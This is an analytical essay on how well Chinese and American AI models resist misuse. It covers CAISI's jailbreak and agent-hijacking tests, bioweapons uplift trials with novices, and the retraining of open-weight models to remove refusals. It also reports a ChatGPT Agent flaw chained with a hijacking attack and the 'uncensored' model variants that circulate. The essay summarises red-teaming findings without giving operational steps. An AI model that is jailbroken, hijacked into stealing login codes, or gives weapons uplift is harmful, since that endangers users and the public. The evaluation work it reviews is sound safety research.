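The kind of request also mattered when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks in which it worked as an agent and had to build attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

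CAISI was clearer about filters in this report than NIST had been in its 2025 announcement. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the American models as customers would get them, with their filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, and warned that DeepSeek's service might give different results. The comparison can't show how much of the gap in biology comes from training, because CAISI left out American open-weight models this time, though it had included one in 2025.

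### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's good results may not have lasted. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepSeek doesn't appear to have announced a similar delay for R1.

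The extra work apparently didn't achieve much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison again includes the protection around Claude. They also noted that CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

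CAISI doesn't appear to have published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model since the spring. By the autumn, the Chinese models that most worried American testers came from other companies.

### Which findings other testers repeated

The 2025 criticisms have fared differently since:

| 2025 finding | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R1-0528 are very easy to jailbreak | DeepSeek found the same of unfiltered R1, and FAR.AI of V4 Pro | Reproduced |
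| R1-0528 refuses few dangerous biology questions | V3.1 refused 5.6% in BioTIER, and CAISI found V4 readier to answer than GLM-5.2 or US models | Reproduced on later models |
| DeepSeek's models comply even with plainly malicious requests | V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests | Out of date |
| Agents built on DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack | CAISI found GLM-5.2 probably more robust than V4, and US closed models more robust than GLM-5.2 | Same order, by the same tester |
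| DeepSeek's models repeat party narratives | CAISI found this again with more questions | Repeated, by the same tester |
| A US model matches DeepSeek at lower cost | V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks | Out of date |
| R1 is three times more biased than Claude | HELM and DeepSeek's own test disagree | Unsettled |

The retest on party narratives added Spanish and Arabic and used an expanded set of questions, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from September. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English. The results show that DeepSeek wasn't unusual among Chinese developers.

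CAISI found that the original R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of its hijacking tests. But DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model couldn't use tools such as search engines, and using tools is most of what an agent does. CAISI was therefore testing R1 on work that its own developer considered it unfit for, a problem nobody seems to have raised at the time. The results for R1-0528 and V3.1 matter more to anyone who was building agents.

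Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated its 24-question test or checked its report that R1 beat Claude on an especially hard set of biology questions. No outside group has confirmed Enkrypt's figures on chemical and biological content, or DeepSeek's most favourable result, in which unsafe answers fell to 4.3% with the filter on. An outside group could rebuild and test most of DeepSeek's filtered system, because R1's weights are public and DeepSeek has published the filter's instructions.

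## How much danger does a model add by answering bioweapons questions?

R1-0528 did not refuse 20 of Anthropic's 24 questions about biological weapons, but that count doesn't measure how much danger the model added. An answer adds little danger unless it is correct, goes beyond what a web search would find, and is something the person asking can act on.

Refusal tests usually don't check whether an answer is correct, though an invented procedure might only waste an attacker's time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that BioTIER counts even an incorrect answer as a non-refusal, and CAISI's biology test has the same limitation.

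### Uplift

Researchers call the danger a model adds its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources already allow. A model that only repeats information a person could find just as easily elsewhere provides no uplift. OpenAI's safety rules rate a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

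Evaluators mostly estimate uplift in two ways. They test what a model knows, using questions written by experts, or they run a trial in which some people have a model and others don't. A trial comes closer to measuring uplift itself, but it can take months. There is no agreed way to do either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this kind of evaluation "methodologically immature". The US government's guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was still a draft in late November 2026. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.)

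### What DeepSeek's models know

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, wrote the four knowledge tests that both OpenAI and Reflection AI used. Two cover practical laboratory work, one with viruses and the other with the human pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. The third covers routine molecular biology, and the fourth requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer.

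The first three tests are harder than ordinary multiple-choice tests. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must choose all the true ones and none of the false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 15 tries at best, so a score of 50% is high. Human experts scored well below 50%, even though they could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

In November 2026, Reflection AI, an American company, published results for 13 open-weight models, including its own new model, Beam. It gave exact scores for a different DeepSeek model on some of the tests, so the table names the model each time. The GPT-5.5 scores come from SecureBio, which tested that model in April 2026 with its biology filter off:

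| Test | Expert reference score | DeepSeek | Best of the 13 open-weight models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (text questions only) | 21.1% | V4 Pro: 52% | GLM-5.2: 56.4% | No comparable score |
| Human pathogens | 31% | V4.1 Flash: 60% | Beam: 61% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | V4 Flash: 47.7% | Kimi K3: 59.3% | 56.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | V4 Pro: 38.2% | Kimi K3: 47.9% | 53.2% |

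Small gaps between the last two columns mean little, because the two testers used different settings and perhaps different editions of some questions. The 15-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology is probably real. But every DeepSeek model in the table scored well above the experts.

Nobody appears to have published the original R1's scores on these tests, but OpenAI ran them on R1-0528 when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and it scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on average. It beat R1-0528, which had a web browser for this comparison, by only 3 to 5 points.

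That makes R1-0528 look much stronger than it did in Anthropic's tests on pandemic pathogens, where it scored far below Claude Sonnet 4. The browser probably helped R1-0528, and the two companies asked about different things. How weak DeepSeek's model looked in 2025 therefore depends heavily on whose test is used. OpenAI judged that even o3 fell short of its "High" level.

### Two trials with novices

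The two largest public trials from this period seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. For each problem, a participant could use either the ordinary internet or several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

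With the models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the human pathogens test, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

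In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

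Only four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Too few people finished for this trial to rule out a worrying effect. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant by the trial's own test. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

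The two trials are compatible if models are much better at supplying answers than at helping a beginner complete weeks of laboratory work, because Zhang and colleagues measured the answers while Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do. A refusal test is less direct evidence of danger than either trial, since it measures only whether the model replies.

### Was R1 too weak to matter?

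Anthropic itself thought R1 wasn't dangerous yet, and biosecurity specialists said much the same of all models at the time. In March 2025, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby wrote in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that the leading models couldn't yet lead to "high-consequence biological harms". If so, the same was presumably true of R1. The laboratory trial supports their view, since its participants had newer models than R1, with the filters off, and still didn't do significantly better.

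People who think the whole concern is overstated can make a broader argument, which would also apply to much stronger models. Making a weapon takes hands-on skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Historians of weapons programmes made this point long before chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues cite Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 work on it. On this view, information was never what weapon-makers lacked, so a chatbot that provides it changes little, and testing whether it does so measures almost nothing important.

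The laboratory results are the best evidence for this view, but they support only part of it. Both trials recruited novices. Someone who already has the hands-on skill may lack only the knowledge, and could gain more from a model than a beginner. SecureBio's testers worried that GPT-5.5 might help experts with sophisticated planning. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were also more than a year old by late 2026.

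Even if the sceptics' broader argument is wrong, R1 probably added very little danger by answering bioweapons questions in early 2025. It was a fairly weak model, and none of its main critics published evidence that it had added more.

### R1 as a warning

Amodei made the better case against DeepSeek. He worried that a company that released a weak model without safeguards might do the same with a strong one, and nobody could recall the weights after their release. Hopkins and colleagues also expected the risk to grow over the next year or two.

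The usual way of judging open-weight releases makes this worse, because developers ask how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with R1-0528 and two other Chinese models, found that gpt-oss added little danger, and released it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that releasing an open Meta model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Reflection AI compared Beam with a dozen other open models and also found no reason to withhold it.

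Each of these judgements may be right, but if every model is only slightly more capable than the last, each can be judged to add little risk while the total risk grows dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider total risk as well as added risk. R1-0528 mattered even if it harmed nobody, because it became part of the baseline for later releases, including an American one.

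By late 2026, DeepSeek's models had become stronger, as forecast (see the table of scores), but their refusals hadn't caught up with those of the best open models. When Reflection AI ran BioTIER on three DeepSeek V4 models, none refused more than 35.9% of the high-risk questions, compared with 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for gpt-oss. The earlier V3.1 had refused 5.6%, so DeepSeek may have improved a good deal and still be well behind.

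It is much less clear that the models had become dangerous. Outscoring experts on a knowledge test is weak evidence of danger. By 2025, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, but novices using such models that year mostly failed in the laboratory.

Reflection AI ran the closest thing to a direct test of strong open-weight models. It recruited 20 people with no scientific background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which beat V4 Pro on World-Class Biology and scored slightly lower on virology. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offered novices "material bio uplift".

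This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Reflection AI was deciding whether to release its own model, and it had no group working without one, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. The zeros are still informative, because a person who scores zero with a model can't have gained anything that the marking could detect. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI treated this person as an outlier, but outliers are the main concern with bioweapons because a single success could cause a catastrophe. One such scorer in a group of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell whether the score was due to the model's help or the person's own ability.

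No evaluator appears to have found material uplift from an open-weight model, but nobody appears to have tested for it thoroughly, and no controlled trial of a DeepSeek model has been published. The companies have been more worried about their own closed models. Anthropic's trials with Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, according to Zhang and colleagues, which helped persuade the company to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. CAISI later judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly level overall with GPT-5, which came out after Opus 4. If Anthropic was right to worry about Opus 4, an open-weight model of similar ability in biology should be at least as worrying, but if the sceptics are right, both worries are premature. A controlled trial of V4 Pro, ideally with some trained biologists among the participants, would help to settle this.

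### Refusals that users can remove

Better refusals from DeepSeek would help less than the tests suggest, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. CAISI therefore called its July 2026 results on GLM-5.2 a "lower bound". It had measured how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone, and someone who removed the model's trained safeguards would get more help from it.

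Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After they retrained it, it refused almost nothing and scored higher than human experts, whose baseline was about 20%. A refusal test would have rated the original model as nearly perfect. They call this the "key flaw" in judging an open-weight release by its refusals, since such tests examine only the version the developer released.

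By this reasoning, Anthropic's 24 questions and CAISI's jailbreak tests reveal little about what a determined attacker could do with R1-0528.

The usual reply is that most people never retrain a model. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and very few people have both. Everyone else gets the model's default behaviour, whether in DeepSeek's app or through another company's website. People using a hosted model can't change its weights, so its refusals are harder to get around, and the company hosting it can add filters or close accounts.

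This is a good reply for hosted services but a weaker one for downloaded models. Unskilled users don't have to retrain a model themselves, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including some derived from R1. Running these versions takes some technical ability, but far less than retraining a model.

Even on hosted models, refusals may be a small obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, although the main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This suggests that a novice who asks ordinary-sounding technical questions can get a lot of help even from models with much better refusal rates than R1-0528's. It doesn't show that the same models would have helped someone who announced a plan to kill people, because most of the trial's problems weren't openly malicious.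 Zhang and colleagues also thought that a plausible but misleading answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to try elsewhere.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that people can get less of it from a retrained copy. OpenAI filtered harmful material on biosecurity from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. In its tests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but put off filtering for specific dangers until future models.

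## Did the critics hold their own models to the same standard?

None of the critics applied the same standard consistently. Anthropic tested Claude harder than it tested DeepSeek's models, and published much more about Claude, including results that made Claude look bad. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of being unsafe without presenting a test of its own, though it was strict with the open-weight model it released itself. CAISI gave Chinese and American models the same tests, but it dealt very differently with the flaws it found in each group.

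A critic could be fair in one way and unfair in another, so the table separates four checks: whether the critic ran the same tests on both sides' models, published as much about both, wanted the same consequences for a bad result, and wrote about both in the same tone.

| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tests | Yes for refusals, and Claude also faced harder tests | No test of DeepSeek in its filing | Same questions, unequal filters, no Llama |
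| Same disclosure | No, far more about Claude | No, far more about gpt-oss | No, far more about DeepSeek |
| Same consequences | Partly | No | No, with some good reasons |
| Same tone | Mixed | No | No in 2025, closer in 2026 |

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, less than three weeks after Amodei's interview. Its safety report, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, lists six evaluations of biological risk. In the most ambitious, people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Experts at Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans.

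Claude roughly doubled average scores, from 24% to 50% for outside participants and from 27% to 57% for Anthropic's own staff. One employee scored 91%. But every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 80% would indicate a dangerous level of ability. It also considered an improvement of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and Claude's was about 2.1 times.

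Claude may have passed that second limit only narrowly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, reports that Anthropic's later trial of Claude 4 had groups of 8 to 10 people. If the earlier groups had about nine people each, and the ranges Anthropic gave are standard deviations, the two trials together put the true improvement between roughly 1.6 and 2.7 times.

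Even so, this was a harder test than most companies set themselves. The institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek had none. Anthropic doesn't appear to have run one with R1 either, which is understandable because it had to decide whether to release Claude, not R1.

Claude's other results were mixed. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts with doctorates did, below the warning level of 27. On a long virology task it scored 69.7%. A score below 50% would have let Anthropic rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and one above 80% would have shown they were needed. The company kept its existing safeguards but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger ones.

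Anthropic judged R1-0528's safeguards by counting refusals, but none of the six evaluations used that measure. Anthropic had explained in the same system card that such counts can mislead, because a good model may respond to a request labelled harmful without giving away anything it shouldn't. It had therefore begun to sort responses into helpful answers, policy violations, appropriate refusals and unnecessary refusals. It announced that Claude 3.7, in its standard mode, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model.

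Clark compared R1-0528 and the two Claude models equally, using the same crude count for each. But Anthropic would not have relied on that count alone to judge Claude.

### The jailbreak filter announced that week

Two days before Amodei's interview appeared, Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts had succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), introduced a filter that checks both what a user asks and what the model answers, which reduced the success rate to 4.4%.

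When Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks", the Claude that customers were using had refusal training and some monitoring, but it did not yet have the filter that stopped most of these attacks.

This doesn't mean Claude was as weak as R1, because Anthropic's 10,000 prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known. In DeepSeek's own test, which picked jailbreaks at random, R1 gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic could have measured the difference by trying its prompts on R1, which was free to download, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

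The company also invited the public to attack the filter for a week. Anthropic published the results, which showed that 339 people got past at least one of its eight questions. Four people got past all eight, one of them using the same jailbreak for every question, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Outsiders can dispute the evidence Anthropic publishes about its own models. In June, Ho and Berg (2025) examined its published reasoning about its next model in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and asked whether such evaluations show what an amateur could do. Nobody can examine Anthropic's test of R1-0528 in the same way. Anthropic also withholds some results about Claude that it says are sensitive, but it shares the full assessment with outside partners.

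Clark complained to Congress that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed what testing, "if any", it did before release. The complaint was fair at the time, though the safety report in Nature supplied some of the missing information a week later.

### OpenAI's filing and gpt-oss

OpenAI's case against DeepSeek in March 2025 was based on ownership and law, including Chinese rules that Lehane wrote would require DeepSeek to hand over user data. His only sentence about harmful answers relied on Cisco's test.

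The filing also proposed different rules for the two countries' developers. The government would examine foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". American companies would cooperate with it "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that did would gain protection from state laws on the safety of advanced models. Lehane's example of such a law was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the year before. Checking foreign software for back doors is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a model will answer dangerous questions. Lehane didn't propose a mandatory test of that for both countries' models.

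OpenAI was much stricter when it prepared to release its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues retrained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking, to test how dangerous a criminal could make it. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger.

OpenAI also reported in the model card that gpt-oss was generally worse than o4-mini at following the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict, a weakness relevant to hijacking.

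No critic has published a similar retraining test of R1, although anyone with enough computing power could have run one.

OpenAI's March filing presented DeepSeek's models as a threat to their users. In August, OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by the availability of DeepSeek's models, using R1-0528 as a baseline. These positions are in some tension, but both can be true, since Lehane was mainly worried about Beijing's control of DeepSeek and Wallace's team about what criminals could already download.

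### CAISI's choice of models and settings

Unlike OpenAI, CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions. In its 2026 test of malicious hacking requests, it also tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model. That was fairer than using one jailbreak on all of them, because one that works on DeepSeek might not work on Claude.

The test settings were less equal. In its July 2026 report, CAISI left the American companies' filters on for the safety tests but turned them off when it measured the models' capabilities. It explained both choices, and each is reasonable on its own. Customers do get the filters, and leaving them on would have hidden some of the models' ability. Together, though, the choices favor the American models, because a customer with the filters on might not get all the ability that CAISI measured.

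CAISI also seems to have left out Llama, the American model that would have been most embarrassing, since Cisco's attack had worked on it almost as often as on R1. NIST's notices about the centre's work up to December 2026 include evaluations of several Chinese models but apparently none of Llama. CAISI's remit covered American systems too, but gpt-oss is the only American open-weight model whose safeguard results it appears to have published.

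### Private repairs and a public report

On 12 September 2025, 18 days before CAISI published its DeepSeek report, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI had helped them find security vulnerabilities in their own products.

CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and do tasks on a user's behalf, and found two new flaws. Combined with a hijacking attack, these could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI at once, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

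That success rate isn't comparable with the lower figure for R1, where hijacked agents based on the model tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests. A team of experts built an attack specifically for ChatGPT Agent, whereas CAISI tested R1 with a standard set of simulated tasks. If the same team had spent as long on a DeepSeek agent, its attack would probably have succeeded at least as often.

Anthropic gave government testers early versions of its filters and copies of Claude with different levels of protection. The testers found several jailbreaks that worked across many questions, and one led the company to redesign the filter instead of patching it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the kinds of flaws but gives no success rate for any attack.

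NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's work with the two companies in three paragraphs. It gives no scores and refers readers to the companies' posts. Five days later, NIST published failure rates for DeepSeek, along with Lutnick's warning about foreign AI.

There are good arguments for treating the two cases differently. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with the centre in August 2024, and they might stop giving it access to unreleased models if it published whatever it found. They could also fix a hosted product for every user at once. DeepSeek can't fix copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, so a public warning may be the only way to help those users. The DeepSeek report also revealed little to attackers, because the jailbreaks were already public. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were new, and announcing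 them before they were fixed would have put people at risk.

However, DeepSeek runs an app and a paid service that it can change, and it keeps releasing new models. A private report on R1-0528 could have helped it make V3.1 harder to attack, but there is no sign that CAISI offered one. Treating the two companies differently also gives buyers uneven information. The government announced how often DeepSeek's agents obeyed an attacker, but buyers know about the 50% figure for ChatGPT Agent only because OpenAI chose to publish it after fixing the problem.

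The arguments for discretion also don't apply to Llama. Nobody can recall Llama or R1, so by the same reasoning Llama's users need a public warning too. A confidentiality agreement probably isn't the explanation. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported in 2026 that the centre had added those three companies to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta was not among the five.

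The centre had once been more open about an American model. In November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute found that public jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards it tested in most cases. Anthropic later measured its 86% on the same version of Claude. The finding resembled the one about DeepSeek a year later, but the institute presented it as consistent with what researchers had seen in other AI systems and didn't treat it as a reason to distrust American AI.

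### What should follow from a bad result?

Anthropic's safety policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. The baseline is AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The company requires ASL-3 for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, so the company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it hadn't established that it was. Some outside testers had also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before.

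Anthropic therefore gave Opus 4 the filter it had announced in February, at first only for biological weapons. The company also added monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the weights. The filter was a real burden, since filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4, which was weaker in biology, did not get the same protections. By 2026 Anthropic was using the stronger protections more widely, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

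R1 was much too weak to need ASL-3 under these rules, but it would have failed ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and some defence against theft of the weights. R1 had little of this training, and defending weights against theft is meaningless when anyone may download them. Anthropic's complaint about refusals was thus consistent with what it asked of itself. But the theft requirement would exclude every open-weight model, including Llama and gpt-oss, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have campaigned against either.

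Anthropic proposed different remedies for its own models and DeepSeek's. When Claude's results became worrying, Anthropic added safeguards. When Representative Stevens asked what Congress should do about models like R1, Anthropic's Jack Clark recommended keeping DeepSeek from "the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers", meaning above all advanced chips. Restricting chips might delay a dangerous future model, but it wouldn't make R1 refuse harmful requests.

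He also asked for government testing of all advanced models, "particularly those from foreign developers located in authoritarian countries". Six months earlier Anthropic had asked for government testing of any powerful system, "foreign or domestic", without that emphasis. It had added that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers like itself to test for them, so on testing, at least, it wanted a rule that would bind it as well as DeepSeek.

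Anthropic's safety commitments were voluntary, and it could change them. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The criticism is fair, but DeepSeek had no published safety policy.

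Anthropic, too, later became less open to outside testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that in September 2026 the company did not give the British institute's testers access to Claude Mythos 5.1 until after its release. Testing after release can still find flaws, but too late to fix them before anyone uses the model.

The US government has also restricted an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, to which CAISI belongs, required a licence for the public distribution of a new Anthropic model. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, names it as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and calls the step a significant new use of export law. This was a heavier formal consequence than CAISI's report on DeepSeek, which imposed no restrictions. But it is hard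 to count this as equal treatment, because the department was controlling the spread of a very capable American model, not punishing weak safeguards.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their filters for the tests, so the results mostly reflected the models themselves. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

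Anthropic found that two models from its competitor OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini, were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", as quoted in FoxxeLabs' news digest *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount*. But it also found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests in simulated conversations, including requests about biological weapons.

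This finding is very close to what Amodei and Clark had said about R1, and GPT-4o was then one of the most widely used models in the world. Yet Anthropic reported it calmly, as one result of a pilot study, alongside faults in Claude. It didn't rank GPT-4o as the worst model it had ever tested or suggest that OpenAI's nationality or owners were relevant. The public version of ChatGPT had filters that Anthropic's testers did not face, which is a reason for calm, but a company running R1 can add filters too.

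About two weeks later, Clark told Congress that most American models have guardrails, while Chinese models like DeepSeek's "often lack basic safeguards". He didn't mention GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. His statement may still be right as a generalisation, since DeepSeek's models did worse than GPT-4o in every jailbreak test that included both. But Anthropic by then had recent evidence that American models had the problem too, and the members of Congress who had asked about the problem would have benefited from hearing that.

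The exercise also gave each company a reason to evaluate the other fairly, because each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. DeepSeek never had a partner with such a reason to be fair, and it had no comparable report on Claude to publish until its Nature supplement came out in September.

CAISI's tone towards the two countries differed even more in 2025. NIST wrote that the centre's scientists were there "to protect American AI innovations", and within a week its announcement on DeepSeek quoted Lutnick boasting that American AI "dominates". The assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was much drier the following July. CAISI called the model's record on safeguards and security "mixed" and drew no conclusion about foreign AI.

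## Were the safety claims competitive or geopolitical positioning?

Some of the claims were positioning, and OpenAI's filing is the clearest case. It presented no safety tests of its own and used DeepSeek to argue for things OpenAI already wanted, including freer use of copyrighted material. Anthropic had run tests, and it had worried about AI and biological weapons long before R1. But the remedy it pushed hardest for, keeping advanced chips out of China, would not have made DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous questions. CAISI was following a White House instruction to look for problems in Chinese models. The instruction helps explain what CAISI tested and published, but not why jailbreaks worked so easily on R1-0528.

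### What the critics asked for

Amodei made his main demand, limits on selling advanced chips to China, before he mentioned any bioweapons test. On 29 January 2025, two days after the stock market crash, he argued that R1 made these limits "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" in an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He also wrote, NBC DFW reported, that he did not see DeepSeek itself as an adversary. A week later, in the interview about bioweapons, he told ChinaTalk that the government should also ban sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market. The H20 is poor at training models but good at running them, and reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing power to run.

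In its March filing, Anthropic discussed model safety and chip exports separately. It cited R1's answers about biological weapons as a reason for the government to test powerful models, "foreign or domestic". Under a heading about widening the American lead, it asked for controls on the H20, anti-smuggling agreements with countries that host very large data centres, and a lower limit on the orders that buyers in some countries can place without review. The existing limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

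OpenAI asked for more. Lehane wanted American diplomats to win customers for American AI in "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies". For the friendliest countries, which he called Tier I, he listed security conditions that data centres might have to meet, including a ban on Chinese equipment and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of researchers at Georgia Tech, described this as a call to ban Chinese models in all Tier I countries. Lehane's wording is narrower, covering data centres and arguably only models that violate privacy. But he had already written that DeepSeek's users gave up their privacy and security, so he presumably meant the ban to cover DeepSeek.

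Lehane also used DeepSeek in an argument about copyright, which has nothing to do with whether R1 is safe. He argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on anything while American ones lose the protection of fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

CAISI's instructions came from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the centre was to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate. It was also to look for security flaws and possible backdoors in adversaries' systems, and to assess the dangers of the most advanced models "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

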